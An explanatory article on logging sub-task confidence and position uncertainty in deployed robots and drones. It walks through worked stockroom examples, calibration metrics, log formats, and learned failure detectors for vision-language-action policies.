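# Monitoring sub-task confidence in deployed robots and drones to find where task chains fail

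## What are task chains, sub-task confidence and runtime telemetry?

Robots and drones do most of their useful work in task chains. A task chain is a series of sub-tasks in a fixed order, where each sub-task starts from the state the last one left. For example, a warehouse robot drives to a shelf, picks something up and takes it elsewhere. An inspection drone takes off, flies to a structure, photographs it, returns and lands. Each sub-task has its own start condition and test of success, and the point where one ends and the next begins is a handoff.

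Runtime telemetry is the stream of measurements, such as battery charge and motor temperature, that a machine records and sends out while it works. Researchers and engineers now want to add confidence, a number that should express how likely the current sub-task or the whole task is to succeed. They also want to add a measure of how accurately the machine has estimated its own position.

### A chain in numbers

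For example, a stockroom robot that fetches items for a person at a packing table might have a chain of six sub-tasks. The table lists an invented but plausible success rate for each and shows what would happen to 1,000 runs through the chain.

| Sub-task | Success rate among runs that reach it | Runs still going, of 1,000 | Runs lost here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to the shelf | 0.99 | 990 | 10 |
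| Dock in front of it | 0.97 | 960 | 30 |
| Find the item | 0.98 | 941 | 19 |
| Grasp it | 0.90 | 847 | 94 |
| Carry it to the packing table | 0.99 | 839 | 8 |
| Place it | 0.96 | 805 | 34 |

The chain succeeds only if all six sub-tasks do, so its success rate is the product of their six success rates, about 0.805. Each sub-task succeeds at least nine times in ten, but about one item in five never arrives. A manager who sees only the end-of-task score knows that 805 runs succeeded, but not that the grasp caused 94 of the 195 failures. A robot with success rates of 0.90 for docking and 0.97 for grasping would have the same end score but need a different repair.

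*HospitalBench* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of count for simulated hospital chores, each a chain of five sub-tasks with no reset in between. Three AI models steered a robot through 15 runs. All 15 runs completed the first sub-task, 8 the second, 4 the third, and 2 the fourth and fifth. Seven of the thirteen failures therefore happened at the second sub-task, the first one for which the models had no step-by-step guidance. Each model ran only once on each chore and start state, so the numbers can help identify sub-tasks to examine but cannot be used as failure rates.

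Two faults can lower the final success rate equally but break the task chain at different points. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboCasa-Shift*, disturbed a robot on four simulated kitchen tasks. Turning its outside camera by up to six degrees cut the success rate by 0.188, and so did slightly blurring all its images. Among the runs that each disturbance turned from success into failure, 4 of 21 (19.0%) broke down before the first milestone with the turned camera and 8 of 22 (36.4%) with the blur, a gap that chance could explain. The result was clearer with heavier blur, where all 59 of the runs that turned into failures broke down before the first milestone.

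### Each rate depends on the step before

Multiplying the six rates is valid only because each one is conditional. The 0.90 for grasping is the success rate among runs that reached the grasp, from whatever state the earlier sub-tasks left. The product of such rates is exact even if the sub-tasks influence one another. An engineer who places the robot neatly in front of the shelf and tries the grasp a hundred times measures the success rate from a clean start, and a product of clean-start rates can be far too high.

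In the stockroom, for example, suppose that the robot stops close to the mark in six docks out of seven, and that the grasp then succeeds 95% of the time. In the seventh, it stops a little to one side, still within the tolerance of the docking test, and the grasp succeeds only 60% of the time. The average is 90%, as in the table. In the log, docking looks reliable and grasping looks weak, although many of the grasp failures began with the robot's position at the dock.

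Rui, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition*, describe semantic handoff failures, in which a skill passes its own end test but leaves a state from which the next skill cannot start. For example, a robot may pass the test for "go to the can" by stopping where it can see the can but not reach it, or it may open a door and lose sight of the object behind it. The team tested the same learned skills from clean starts and in chains, using simulated household tasks. Selected skills for moving, grasping, placing and door-opening succeeded 77 to 100% of the time from clean starts, but in chains the robot completed an average of 19.5% of the planned steps.

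Some of that drop occurs because failures compound across steps. The plans averaged about twelve steps, and a robot that succeeded at each step 77% of the time and stopped at its first failure would complete roughly 27% of a twelve-step plan. The observed figure is lower, even though the robot could retry and replan. One person scored progress from video and gave no credit for alternative routes to the goal, which probably lowers the figure somewhat, and the team ran each task only three times. Even so, it is hard to explain why the observed figure is lower than the estimate without the handoffs.

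Docking before a grasp is the best-studied handoff of this sort. *Learning to Move from and for Manipulation Policies* (2026) describes how a robot that can close a refrigerator from a good position may fail when it starts farther away. *N2M* (2025) attributes the gap between driving and handling to the extreme sensitivity of handling policies to their starting pose. Wang and colleagues measured this sensitivity for one policy in simulation by randomly shifting the robot's base before each run, with standard deviations of 2, 5 and 10 cm and some rotation. Success fell from 0.738 by 0.075, 0.150 and 0.263, respectively, and only the first drop is within chance. The drop also varied by task. At the largest shift, rinsing a sink lost 0.55 and soaking a pan lost 0.05, so a single docking tolerance is unlikely to suit every item on a shelf.

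Failure counts also show that docking matters, though it is not the main cause of failure. *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026) attributes 81 failed episodes of a robot that drives and handles objects to planning (21.0%), navigation and base positioning (25.9%) and local manipulation (53.1%). In many of these episodes, the robot reached the right part of the room but stopped where its arm could not do the next job. The count gives each failure one primary cause, but a grasp that misses because the base was slightly out of position could reasonably go in either of the last two categories.

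### Policies, localisation and live monitoring

A robot's policy is the rule that turns what it senses into movement. Programmers often write policies by hand for tasks such as driving along a mapped aisle. Policies for grasping unfamiliar objects are harder to write by hand, so engineers increasingly use learned ones. Agia's Stanford dissertation, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), describes the usual method, in which people operate robots through tasks such as folding clothes or making coffee, and a neural network learns to imitate the commands they gave in response to the sensor data.

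A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a learned policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, explain that developers typically build a VLA on top of a model already trained on images and text, which was itself developed from a language model. The VLA therefore starts with broad knowledge of objects and words, but Agia notes that it can still fail when an object's shape or position, the lighting or the wording of the instruction changes, and that its designers may be unable to foresee which of these changes will cause a failure. A confidence figure for a VLA has to come from the network itself or from something around it, for instance from the probabilities the network assigns to its chosen movements.

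Localisation is the machine's running estimate of its position and orientation. A wheeled robot can keep this estimate by adding up its measured movements, but small errors accumulate. In the hospital runs of Jena and colleagues, the robot's estimate at the end of a run was between 0.4 and 43.2 cm from its true position, with a median of 6.7 cm. Errors of this size are similar to the base shifts that made Wang and colleagues' robot noticeably less successful. A machine can also estimate how large its error may be, usually as a covariance, but that estimate can be wrong too.

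Before release, a tester runs many attempts under chosen conditions, records how each one ended, and calculates a success rate. This is easy in a simulator, because the test software can directly read the robot's true position or whether the bowl is in the cabinet. A monitor is software that reads telemetry during operation and raises an alarm when a signal crosses a threshold. In the stockroom, it can't read the true state directly and has to judge one unfinished attempt from the cameras, gripper and wheels. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) defines a monitor as a function that turns everything the robot has observed and done so far into one number, which is higher the less the run resembles a successful one. A good monitor distinguishes failures from successes early.

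Agia argues for monitoring because no amount of training data covers everything a robot will encounter in homes, offices and shops, so some failures will happen in the field, where they are serious and often irreversible. Some critics may think improving the policy is a better remedy, but a monitor could help in the meantime. In the stockroom example, after a successful dock, the average rates give an 84% chance that the remaining four sub-tasks will all succeed. If the robot docked off to one side and its grasp confidence is 0.60, that chance falls to 56%. Docking again would take a few seconds, with no risk of dropping an item because the gripper is still empty.

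### Calibration and discrimination

Using the 0.60 this way assumes that it is calibrated. Calibration means that reported confidence matches observed frequency, so that 80% of the attempts a robot reports at 80% succeed. Discrimination is how well a signal's ranking of attempts separates failures from successes, whatever its numerical scale. A signal can have either property without the other.

Take ten grasp attempts, of which eight succeed, and two confidence signals recorded before each one.

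| Attempt | Outcome | Signal A | Signal B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | success | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 2 | success | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 3 | failure | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 4 | success | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 5 | success | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 6 | success | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 7 | success | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 8 | failure | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 9 | success | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 10 | success | 0.95 | 0.80 |

Signal A ranks the attempts perfectly, since both failures have lower scores than every success. But it is badly calibrated, because attempts at 0.90 should nearly always succeed, and the two attempts with that score failed. Signal B is perfectly calibrated, because eight of the ten attempts at 0.80 succeeded, but it can't be used to pick out the two failures.

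Three measures put figures on this.

- AUROC measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Signal A orders all 16 such pairs correctly and scores 1.0. Signal B ties on every pair and scores 0.5, which is chance.
- Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration. Sort the attempts into groups of similar confidence, take the gap in each group between average confidence and actual success rate, and average the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group. For signal A this is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.22. For signal B it is 0.
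- The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, with success as 1 and failure as 0. Lower is better, and both kinds of fault raise it. Signal A scores 0.164 and signal B 0.160.

The two signals have almost the same Brier score, but an operator would much prefer signal A. An alarm threshold anywhere between 0.90 and 0.95 on signal A would catch both failures without stopping any good runs. Signal A is also easy to correct, because anyone with a record of past outcomes can map its two values to more accurate ones without changing their order. No mapping can make signal B distinguish one attempt from another. *Calibration of medical diagnostic classifier scores to the probability of disease* discusses such mappings for medical tests and calls it a misconception that a score must lose discrimination to gain calibration.

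Ranking alone is not enough when someone has to decide whether a score justifies an action. Doctors face this problem with disease risks, and *Beyond AUC*, a guide for cancer clinicians, advises against using a model that ranks well but has poor calibration and no net benefit for patients. Whether the stockroom robot should take ten seconds to dock again depends on whether its score of 0.60 really means a six-in-ten chance.

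Zollo and Zemel found the same split in simulated runs of a VLA. Averaging all the confidence figures since the start of a run, instead of using only the latest, separated successes from failures better but generally worsened the ECE. Near the end of the runs, even the group of attempts with the lowest averaged confidence had high figures, though almost none of them succeeded. They also point out that a well-calibrated policy may fail often. A robot that reports 30% confidence and succeeds three times in ten is of little use to the packer, even though it is perfectly calibrated.

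The case for recording sub-task confidence and position uncertainty therefore involves three claims, each of which needs its own evidence. The first is that machines can produce these signals for each sub-task, early enough to matter. The second is that the record helps people intervene during a run and find the faulty link afterwards. The third is that the signals are accurate, so that sub-tasks given a confidence of 0.60 succeed about 60% of the time and a stated position error of 2 cm is about 2 cm. Signal A would be useful for alarms even if all its figures were wrong. When a signal arrives too late to save a run, an engineer may still use it to see that the dock, not the grasp, needs work.

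## What would a robot have to record about each sub-task?

An engineer can trace a bad grasp back to the docking only if the robot recorded something about the docking at the time. The simplest record is one short entry for each attempt at a sub-task, always with the same fields so that people can count and compare thousands of them. This invented entry describes a docking that ended slightly to one side of the mark.

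| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Robot and task chain | robot 07, order 4182 (fetch one item) |
| Sub-task and attempt | 2 of 6, "dock in front of the shelf", attempt 1 |
| Start condition | shelf marker in view and less than 1 m away: met |
| Start time | 10:42:05.120 UTC |
| Confidence | 0.93, at the start time |
| Definition of the confidence | probability that this attempt passes the independent end check |
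| Software versions | docking policy 3.1, confidence model 2.4, map 18 |
| End signal from the docking policy | "docked", 10:42:17.380 UTC |
| Goal | x 12.400 m, y 3.100 m, heading 90.0° |
| Position estimate at the end | x 12.410 m, y 3.104 m, heading 90.5° |
| Covariance of that estimate | variances 2.25 cm² (x), 1.44 cm² (y), 0.36 square degrees (heading); other entries 0 |
| Independent end check | camera on the shelf marker, 10:42:17.610 UTC: 3.1 cm to the side, heading off by 1.1°; limits 4 cm and 3°; passed |
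| Interventions | none |
| Outcome of the sub-task | success |
| Outcome of the chain | failure at sub-task 4 (grasp), attempt 1 |

### What the fields are for

The order number links the entry to the other sub-tasks in the same chain, and the attempt number distinguishes retries. If each docking attempt succeeds 80% of the time, independently of the others, a robot allowed three attempts will eventually dock 99.2% of the time. A log that kept only the last attempt would show that 99.2% success rate, making a confidence of 0.80 look far too low even though it is correct for a single attempt.

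A robot would have to record the definition of each confidence value, because the value means little without it. *SeqVLA* (Yang, An and colleagues, 2025) adds an output between 0 and 1 to a robot policy, where a value near 0 means that the current sub-task is finished. In the stockroom entry, a value near 0 would mean that the dock is about to fail, so pooling the two values would give meaningless results. The time of the reading matters too, since Zollo and Zemel got different calibration from the latest value and from an average over the run. The software version also matters, because a retrained confidence model may give 0.93 to attempts that the old one scored at 0.80.

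The end check should use evidence other than the policy's own output. In *DeepInsight II*, Li, Kang and colleagues (2026) ran each of a robot's skills alone and recorded its end signal, its start condition and an end condition that an outsider could verify. They then compared the state each software module reported with a state reconstructed from other evidence. They simulated 20 runs of a chain in which a robot finds a person, greets them and presents a car, and 10 runs failed. In 6 of those, the modules on both sides of the break had reported success, so a log of the modules' own reports would have shown nothing wrong there. In the stockroom, a camera reading of the shelf marker can check the dock, a weight sensor in the gripper can check the grasp, and the packer's barcode scan can check the delivery.

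The entry stores the measured offset as well as the word "passed" because an independent check is only as good as its sensor. The robot's position estimate placed it 1 cm to the side of the goal, but the camera measured 3.1 cm. The diagonal entries of the covariance are variances, so 2.25 cm² corresponds to a standard deviation of 1.5 cm. The 2.1 cm gap between the two measurements is therefore 1.4 standard deviations, which is not unusual for one dock. If the gap were that large at most docks, the engineer would have reason to doubt the covariance, the camera or the marker's place on the map.

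Such comparisons fail if the clocks disagree. A robot moving towards the shelf at 20 cm a second covers 2 cm in 0.1 s, so a camera image timestamped 0.1 s late produces a false position error larger than the stated 1.5 cm. In the discussion of *[Release] AI Flight Integrity Observer*, a monitoring tool for the open-source PX4 autopilot, a commenter agrees with the developer's warning about mismatched clocks on a drone's autopilot and its onboard companion computer. Recording both when a program sent a message and when the recorder received it helps, because the difference shows any delay.

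### Interventions and outcomes

Calibration can't be computed without recorded outcomes, and two are useful here. The sub-task's own result helps show whether 0.93 was a fair confidence for docking. The robot adds the chain's result to the entry when the chain ends, so the engineer can count how often an off-centre dock comes before a failed grasp.

Interventions make the outcome harder to define. Suppose the robot reports 0.60 confidence for each of 100 grasps, a worker steps in during 30 of them, and 50 of the other 70 succeed. Counting every intervention as a failure gives a success rate of 50%, and leaving those grasps out gives 71%. Without the interventions, the rate could have been anything from 50% to 80%. Recording those 30 grasps as "interrupted", rather than as successes or failures, preserves this uncertainty.

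Existing industrial status codes hide some human interventions. VDA 5050, published by Germany's automotive industry association, VDA (2026), is a standard for messages between mobile robots and the software that directs a fleet. It gives each order and action an identifier and each action a status, such as RUNNING, RETRIABLE, FINISHED or FAILED. If someone switches the robot to manual mode, the robot cancels its waiting actions and reports them as FAILED, although it never tried them. An action that failed but allows a retry can also move to FINISHED because an operator fixed the problem by hand. A success rate computed from these codes alone would mix the robot's results with people's. The standard also has a field for the operating mode, with values including INTERVENED, so an engineer can separate many of these cases by storing the mode with the status. Li and colleagues treat interventions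 and emergency stops as separate outcomes of a run, and they also log the resets that a person has to approve.

### Who declares that a step has ended

A rule usually marks the end of a hand-programmed sub-task. Under VDA 5050, a robot drives through a series of points called nodes, and its own software determines when it has passed each one. The robot must be within an allowed distance of the node and, if the order sets a heading, within an allowed angle of that heading.

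That option can cause trouble at the handoff. Li and colleagues' driving skill ended as soon as the robot's position was right, but the greeting that followed required the robot to face the person. When the team tested this handoff alone, 8 of 10 attempts failed until they added a heading check, even though the driving skill met its end condition each time. It is therefore safer for the engineer to base an end condition on the next sub-task's start condition. For the dock, the engineer would work out where the arm can reach the item from before choosing the 4 cm limit.

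A single end-to-end policy may have no explicit steps. It receives an instruction such as "pack the salad" and produces movements until somebody stops it, so nothing in the software marks where one confidence value should end and another begin. Yang and colleagues trained π0, a VLA, on complete recordings of two packing jobs, one with seven sub-tasks and one with repeated steps. The policy handled the objects about as well as their modified version but often repeated finished steps or did them out of order.

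Their remedy was the extra output mentioned above, a small classifier that reads the same internal features the network uses to compute its movements. When its value falls below 0.2, the software stops the arm, returns it to a home position and gives the policy the instruction for the next sub-task. At a threshold of 0.1 the robot rarely stopped, and at high thresholds it stopped too soon. The modified policy made no ordering mistakes, and the remaining failures came from handling the objects. The classifier may not account for all of the improvement, because the team also trained the modified policy on separate sub-tasks with their own instructions, and the return to the home position gave every sub-task a similar start. For telemetry, the main gain is an explicit boundary between sub-tasks that the robot can log as it happens. The classifier's value only indicates that a step is over, so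 a separate check has to establish whether it went well.

Models can also be wrong about whether they have finished. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models that acted on camera images in 1,000 episodes. Each model had to end with a report, which the test software compared with the true state of the world. Among models that reached the goal about equally often, scores differed by up to 19.7 percentage points when success also required a correct final report. One of these models tended to reach the goal and then keep going without ending the episode. This is a good reason to store the policy's end signal and the independent check in separate fields, each with its own timestamp.

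Where the policy gives no end signal, software can cut the recording into sub-tasks afterwards. Several research teams do this to prepare training data:

- *VP-VLA* (2026) uses upward movements of the arm as the sign of a new step. The more common cue, the gripper opening or closing, does not work when a robot scoops beans, because it holds the spoon nearly the whole time.
- *PDRVLA* (2026) samples about one frame a second, predicts which sub-task each stretch belongs to, and labels everything after the last boundary "done". At one frame a second, a boundary can be wrong by about a second, in which the docking robot covers 20 cm. The sampling is denser for short recordings.
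- *Cortex* (2026) starts from an ordered list of sub-task names and computes the best places to put the boundaries. Each resulting entry holds a start frame, an end frame, a description of the action and the name of a skill.

These methods suit demonstrations that go roughly to plan. *Cortex* requires the boundaries to follow the order of the list, so a run in which the robot dropped the item and went back for it would probably fit badly. Engineers most want to examine runs like this. Boundaries that software finds after a run also can't be used for alarms during it.

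The problem almost disappears in a simulator. At every time step, Wang and colleagues' tracking software checks the simulated world, without querying the policy, to see whether the current sub-goal is true. When it is, the software records the step and moves on to the next sub-goal.

### What existing robot software already records

Much of the software needed to carry these records already exists in ROS, the widely used open-source robot software, in which separate programs exchange messages over named channels. Its standard message for reporting a component's health, *DiagnosticStatus*, has a level (OK, WARN, ERROR or STALE), the component's name, a text, a hardware identifier and a list of labelled values that developers can define. ROS developers built the diagnostics system around hardware and its drivers, so the message has no fields for a sub-task, an attempt or a confidence. A developer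 can put all three in the list, but then every company will choose its own labels. NVIDIA's *Greenwave Monitor* tracks the rate and delay of messages, another part of ordinary health monitoring. It can detect that the camera has stopped sending, but not that the robot has docked off-centre.

Fleet messages are closer to a sub-task record. ROS's *VDA5050State* carries the order's identifier, the status of the current action and the last node the robot reached. A TU Dresden data model of the vehicle's state also includes an optional localisation score and deviation range for the position. VDA requires a robot to send its state when something relevant changes, or at least every 30 seconds. A 12-second dock could therefore produce only one message at the start and one at the end, which is enough to count outcomes but not to see a dock going wrong.

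The ROS forum thread *[Discussion] Why Vision-Guided Robots Still Fail in Production Even When Detection Works* describes assembly robots whose grasp slowly drifts away from the object while detection confidence stays high, messages flow normally and the planning software reports success. The causes it lists include mismatched timestamps and heat, which gradually spoils the calibration between the camera and the arm. The developer who wrote the post gives no failure counts and is promoting a monitoring package. Still, the account is plausible, because a detector's confidence is about whether the object is in the image, and a miscalibrated arm can miss an object that the camera has identified correctly. Storing the gripper's intended and measured positions would expose the drift.

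The same package underlies runtime_integrity, which the developer describes in *[Release] runtime_integrity v0.3-alpha*. Over short time windows, it compares the velocity the software commanded with the motion the robot measured, and publishes the mismatch as a ROS diagnostics message. It never changes a command. The output includes the dominant cause, such as wheel slip, a jump in the position estimate or disturbed timing. In the developer's two samples, the total mismatch score is 1.73 for a slip and 50.76 for a hard jump. He warns that if the localisation software spreads a correction over several frames, the same fault may appear as a general mismatch.

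A tool added in May 2026 replays recorded logs and writes each flagged moment to a table with its time, cause and scores. Engineers can use the rows as labelled failures without searching the recording by hand. The release is an early version and gives no detection rates, and the labels can be no more accurate than the tool itself. The tool would miss the stockroom's bad dock, because a robot that drives exactly as commanded to the wrong place produces no mismatch between commanded and measured motion. It can also miss wheel slip if motion is measured only by counting wheel turns, since a spinning wheel turns as commanded. The table has no column for the sub-task, so engineers have to match its rows to the sub-task entries by time.

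### Data volumes and short buffers

The sub-task entries take almost no space, and even a continuous stream of numbers is small. Fifty 4-byte numbers recorded ten times a second come to 2,000 bytes a second, or about 7 MB an hour. A video stream at 4 Mbit/s takes about 1.8 GB an hour, 250 times as much. Over an eight-hour shift, a robot with three cameras produces about 58 MB of numbers and 43 GB of video. Twenty such robots would need 240 Mbit/s of wireless capacity throughout the shift to send their video live. *Robotics observability*, a glossary page by the software vendor Voxel51, says that robots often have poor and intermittent connections, so their operators must choose the most relevant data to send back.

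A common solution is to record the numbers continuously and keep video only around an alarm. ROS 2's standard recorder, *Rosbag2*, has a snapshot mode for this. It holds the latest messages in a memory buffer, overwrites the oldest, and saves the buffer to disk when another program requests it. One documented setting keeps the last 10 seconds, up to 50 MB. Three compressed streams fill only 15 MB in 10 seconds, but one uncompressed colour camera at 640 by 480 pixels and 30 frames a second would fill 50 MB in less than two seconds.

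A ten-second buffer may also be too short for a task chain. If the robot misses a grasp 30 seconds after docking, the buffer no longer holds the docking. A 60-second buffer for three compressed streams needs about 90 MB, and memory use can reach twice the set limit, according to ROS 2's documentation. The robot could instead save a still image at every handoff, which takes little storage and captures the most important moment. The recorder must also copy in messages that programs send only once, such as the map, or the engineer may be unable to replay the clip properly.

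Saving data must not slow the robot down. *YERP + rosbag2 snapshot*, a forum proposal for triggering snapshots from a monitor, moves the writing to a background process with a queue of limited length and discards recordings when the queue is full. This protects the robot but can lose recordings when many alarms come at once, so the log should at least include the number dropped. Alarm-triggered video is also biased because it leaves out failures that set off no alarm. Saving video from a small random sample of runs, perhaps one in fifty, would give the engineer some chance of seeing those failures.

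### Labelling work and privacy

A person or an automatic check has to record the outcome of each sub-task. A robot that completes 40 chains an hour produces 240 sub-tasks, and a person who takes 20 seconds to judge each one from video would need 80 minutes for every hour of robot work. Marking where each sub-task starts and ends takes even longer. The annotators for *METIS* (2025) marked the start and end frames of every action in each training video, without gaps, and recorded the action, the hand and the object. Yang and colleagues labelled every frame of their sub-task recordings by hand and counted a placement as finished only when the object was in the container, the gripper was fully open and nothing was touching. Such strict rules make the labels consistent but take time to apply. Automatic end checks can do most of this work, leaving people to judge a random sample and the cases where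 the check's result differs from the policy's.

Cameras also record people who have nothing to do with the task. The stockroom robot films the packer and anyone who walks past, and an inspection drone may film gardens and windows on its way to the structure. Numbers reveal less, but an intervention log with names still shows how often each worker stepped in and how quickly. The operator can reduce the exposure by storing the marker's measured offset instead of the image, blurring faces before any upload, and recording workers' roles instead of their names. Blurring may remove evidence when a person caused the failure, for example by walking between the robot and the shelf. Unless a law on keeping logs requires otherwise, the operator can delete video within days and keep the sub-task entries for months, because it may take that long to collect enough failures to test the confidence figures.

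## Where does a sub-task confidence figure come from?

Engineers can calculate a confidence figure, such as 0.93 for a docking attempt, from the probabilities inside the policy, the agreement between its successive plans, the novelty of the camera images, a classifier trained on past failures, or checks on the conditions that the robot's software depends on. Most of these methods give a raw score that an engineer still has to map to a probability.

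A missed grasp in the stockroom shows how the methods differ. The robot has docked 3.1 cm to the side of its mark and reaches for a small box. The gripper closes beside the box at 4 seconds, the arm lifts at 5 seconds, and the robot drives off empty at 8 seconds. A weight sensor in the gripper would detect the miss when the arm lifts, so a confidence figure is most useful if it falls before the gripper closes.

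### Probabilities of the chosen movements

Some VLAs choose movements in the way that a language model chooses words. For each dimension of the movement, the network assigns a probability to every value on a fixed list, and the robot carries out the most probable one. OpenVLA and MolmoAct, two models of this kind, have seven dimensions, typically three for the hand's position, three for its rotation and one for the gripper. Zollo and Zemel take the probability of the chosen value in each dimension and average the seven:

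$$c_t = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{d=1}^{7}\max_k\, p_{t,k}^{(d)}$$

Here $p_{t,k}^{(d)}$ is the probability that the network assigns at time $t$ to value $k$ in dimension $d$. Suppose that, just before the gripper closes on nothing, the top probabilities are 0.62, 0.58 and 0.71 for position, 0.90, 0.93 and 0.88 for rotation, and 0.99 for the gripper. The mean is 0.80. Position matters most here, but the mean mostly obscures its low probabilities because the other four values are high. The minimum is 0.58. Zollo and Zemel compared several rules for combining the probabilities and used the mean in their main experiments.

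The calculation needs no failure examples and almost no computing time, because the network produces the probabilities anyway. In a version that needs more computing time, the software also runs the network on 20 rewordings of the instruction and averages the resulting confidence values, which is meant to cancel out the effect of word choice. The robot still moves according to the original wording.

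π0 and many other recent policies have no such figure. They output continuous movements, which they generate by starting from random numbers and adjusting them in several steps until they form a smooth motion. This yields one sample from a range of possible motions, without a list of alternatives and their probabilities, so there is no top probability to average. Zollo and Zemel left a baseline for these policies to future work.

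Even where a confidence figure exists, it is only indirectly linked to success. Training makes the network's probabilities reflect how likely the next movement is, not how the job will end. High confidence often accompanies success because a policy tends to assign high probabilities in familiar situations, where it also tends to succeed. In OpenVLA's simulated runs, the gap in confidence between successful and failed runs was widest about halfway through and closed near the end. After an irreversible failure, the policy may still assign a high probability to its next movement.

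In the stockroom, the figure might therefore dip during the reach, when the box appears in an unusual place in the image, and recover once the gripper has closed, because lifting an arm and driving away are routine movements. Zollo and Zemel show a similar dip in a simulated run in which a robot had to put a wine bottle on a rack. Confidence dropped sharply between 20% and 40% of the way through, and the robot later knocked the bottle over. An alarm at the 40% point might have prevented this. In another run, however, confidence fell below the same kind of alarm threshold during a grasp that succeeded.

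### Disagreement between successive plans

Many policies plan a short sequence of movements, carry out the first part and then plan again, so successive plans overlap. If a plan covers 16 steps and the robot carries out 8 before replanning, the old and new plans both cover the next 8 steps. If the policy is working well, the two plans should be similar for those steps.

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a score called STAC. At each replanning, the software draws a batch of plans from the policy and compares it with the previous batch over the steps where they overlap. The comparison uses a statistical distance that is close to zero when both batches could have come from the same distribution. The software then adds up these distances over the run. Comparing single plans would be misleading, because a policy that can pass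 an obstacle on either side may by chance pick the left in one plan and the right in the next. A simpler distance that did not account for this variation performed worse than the baseline methods.

STAC needs successful runs, but no failed ones, to establish what a normal total looks like. It also needs a policy that plans several steps ahead, which rules out OpenVLA, and enough computing power to draw batches of plans. *SAFE* (2025), a study of failure detection for VLAs, reports that drawing ten plans instead of one on a single graphics card took 1.52 times as long for π0 and 2.21 times as long for π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs tokens.

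A policy can also fail by moving steadily toward the wrong place. Agia and colleagues therefore paired STAC with a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, and named the combination Sentinel. The software sends the model a description of the task, the video so far, the elapsed time and the time limit. The model reasons about the robot's progress and answers "ok" or "failure", without a graded confidence. When GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, was given only a single image instead of the video, it classified every run as a failure, including the successful ones.

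The team tested Sentinel on three simulated jobs (pushing a T-shaped block, closing a box and covering an object) and on a real robot pushing a chair. In the box task, the policy succeeded in 91% of runs with familiar boxes and 41% with boxes of unfamiliar sizes. Over both sets, STAC caught 99% of the failures and raised no alarm on 94% of the successes, while the vision-language model caught 77% of the failures. STAC caught only 44% of the failures when the team chose conditions in which the policy mostly failed in a steady, consistent way. Combining it with the vision-language model raised that to 93%, but also raised the false alarm rate by 7 percentage points. With the real chair, Sentinel caught all 10 failures and raised 1 false alarm in 10 successful runs. This is encouraging, but the sample is small, and a detector that catches only three failures in four would catch all 10 about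 once in 18 attempts.

In the missed-grasp example, if the policy keeps switching which side of the box it plans to grip, the STAC total climbs during the reach and the robot can stop before the gripper closes. If every plan leads to the same spot beside the box, STAC stays low, but the vision-language model could still recognise the empty gripper in the video. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to respond, so a question sent at 5 seconds would be answered at about 19 seconds, when the robot has been driving for 11 seconds. That is still early enough to turn back, and newer models may be faster.

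### Novel observations and scattered plans

Cameras can show that a scene is unusual before the arm moves, but this is weak evidence of failure because learned policies succeed in some situations that were not in their training data. In Agia and colleagues' box tests, detectors that measured only image unfamiliarity raised an alarm on every successful run with unfamiliar boxes.

FIPER, a 2025 method from Römer, Kobras and colleagues' *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, raises an alarm only if the scene is unfamiliar and the policy's plans are also scattered. It measures novelty with two neural networks that read the policy's internal summary of the camera image. One has fixed random weights, and the other is trained to reproduce the first network's outputs on images from successful runs. The novelty score is the gap between the two outputs, which is small for images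 similar to the training images and larger for unfamiliar ones.

To measure scatter, the software draws a batch of plans and looks at where each one would put the hand at each future step. It divides the range of positions into bins and calculates the entropy, which is low when the plans fall into a few bins and high when they spread over many. Variance would be the more obvious choice, but it can point the wrong way. Take 16 plans for gripping a box, and look only at the hand's sideways position:

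| Where the 16 plans put the hand | Variance | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 plans 5 cm to the left of centre, 8 plans 5 cm to the right | 25 cm² | 1 bit |
| 2 plans in each of eight neighbouring 1 cm bins around the centre | about 5 cm² | 3 bits |

The plans in the top row show two clear ways to pick up a wide box, and either may work. The plans in the bottom row show no clear strategy, although their variance is five times smaller. The same distinction explains a weakness that Römer and colleagues found in STAC. When a policy could go left or right and commits to the left, its new batch of plans differs greatly from the old one even though nothing is wrong.

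FIPER adds up each score over a short window of recent steps, so one odd image does not trigger an alarm. It needs data from 10 to 50 successful runs and none from failed runs. Tests covered five tasks, including sorting blocks, folding a rope into a pretzel shape and the chair task. On average, FIPER caught 92% of failures and raised no alarm in 65% of successful runs, which gives a balanced accuracy (the mean of those two rates) of 0.78. The best of four existing methods reached 0.69, and STAC 0.68. In failed runs, FIPER's first alarm came 30% of the way through the time allowed, compared with 42% for STAC.

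The scores behind those averages vary widely by task, from 0.96 for the chair to 0.66 for sorting blocks. The team also chose each method's window length and threshold type by its results on these same tasks, so all the figures are probably somewhat optimistic. In a stockroom, where nine grasps in ten succeed, 100 grasps would set off alarms on about 9 of the 10 failures and about 32 of the 90 successes, enough false alarms to annoy people. Raising an alarm when either score was high, with the same threshold type, caught every failure but also flagged 95% of successes.

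FIPER is well suited to the off-centre dock because the box appears in an unfamiliar place, so novelty is high from the start. If the plans are scattered too, FIPER could raise the alarm while the gripper is still open. If the policy can handle the offset, its plans are similar and the robot carries on. But if the plans all target the same wrong spot, FIPER misses the failure, as STAC does.

### A classifier on the policy's internal activations

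A network's activations are the numbers it computes as it turns an image into a movement. *SAFE* describes a small classifier that reads the activations of a VLA's last layer, just before the network converts them into a movement, and outputs a failure score. The method works for both π0 and OpenVLA because every VLA has such activations. It adds less than a millisecond to each decision, and training usually takes under a minute.

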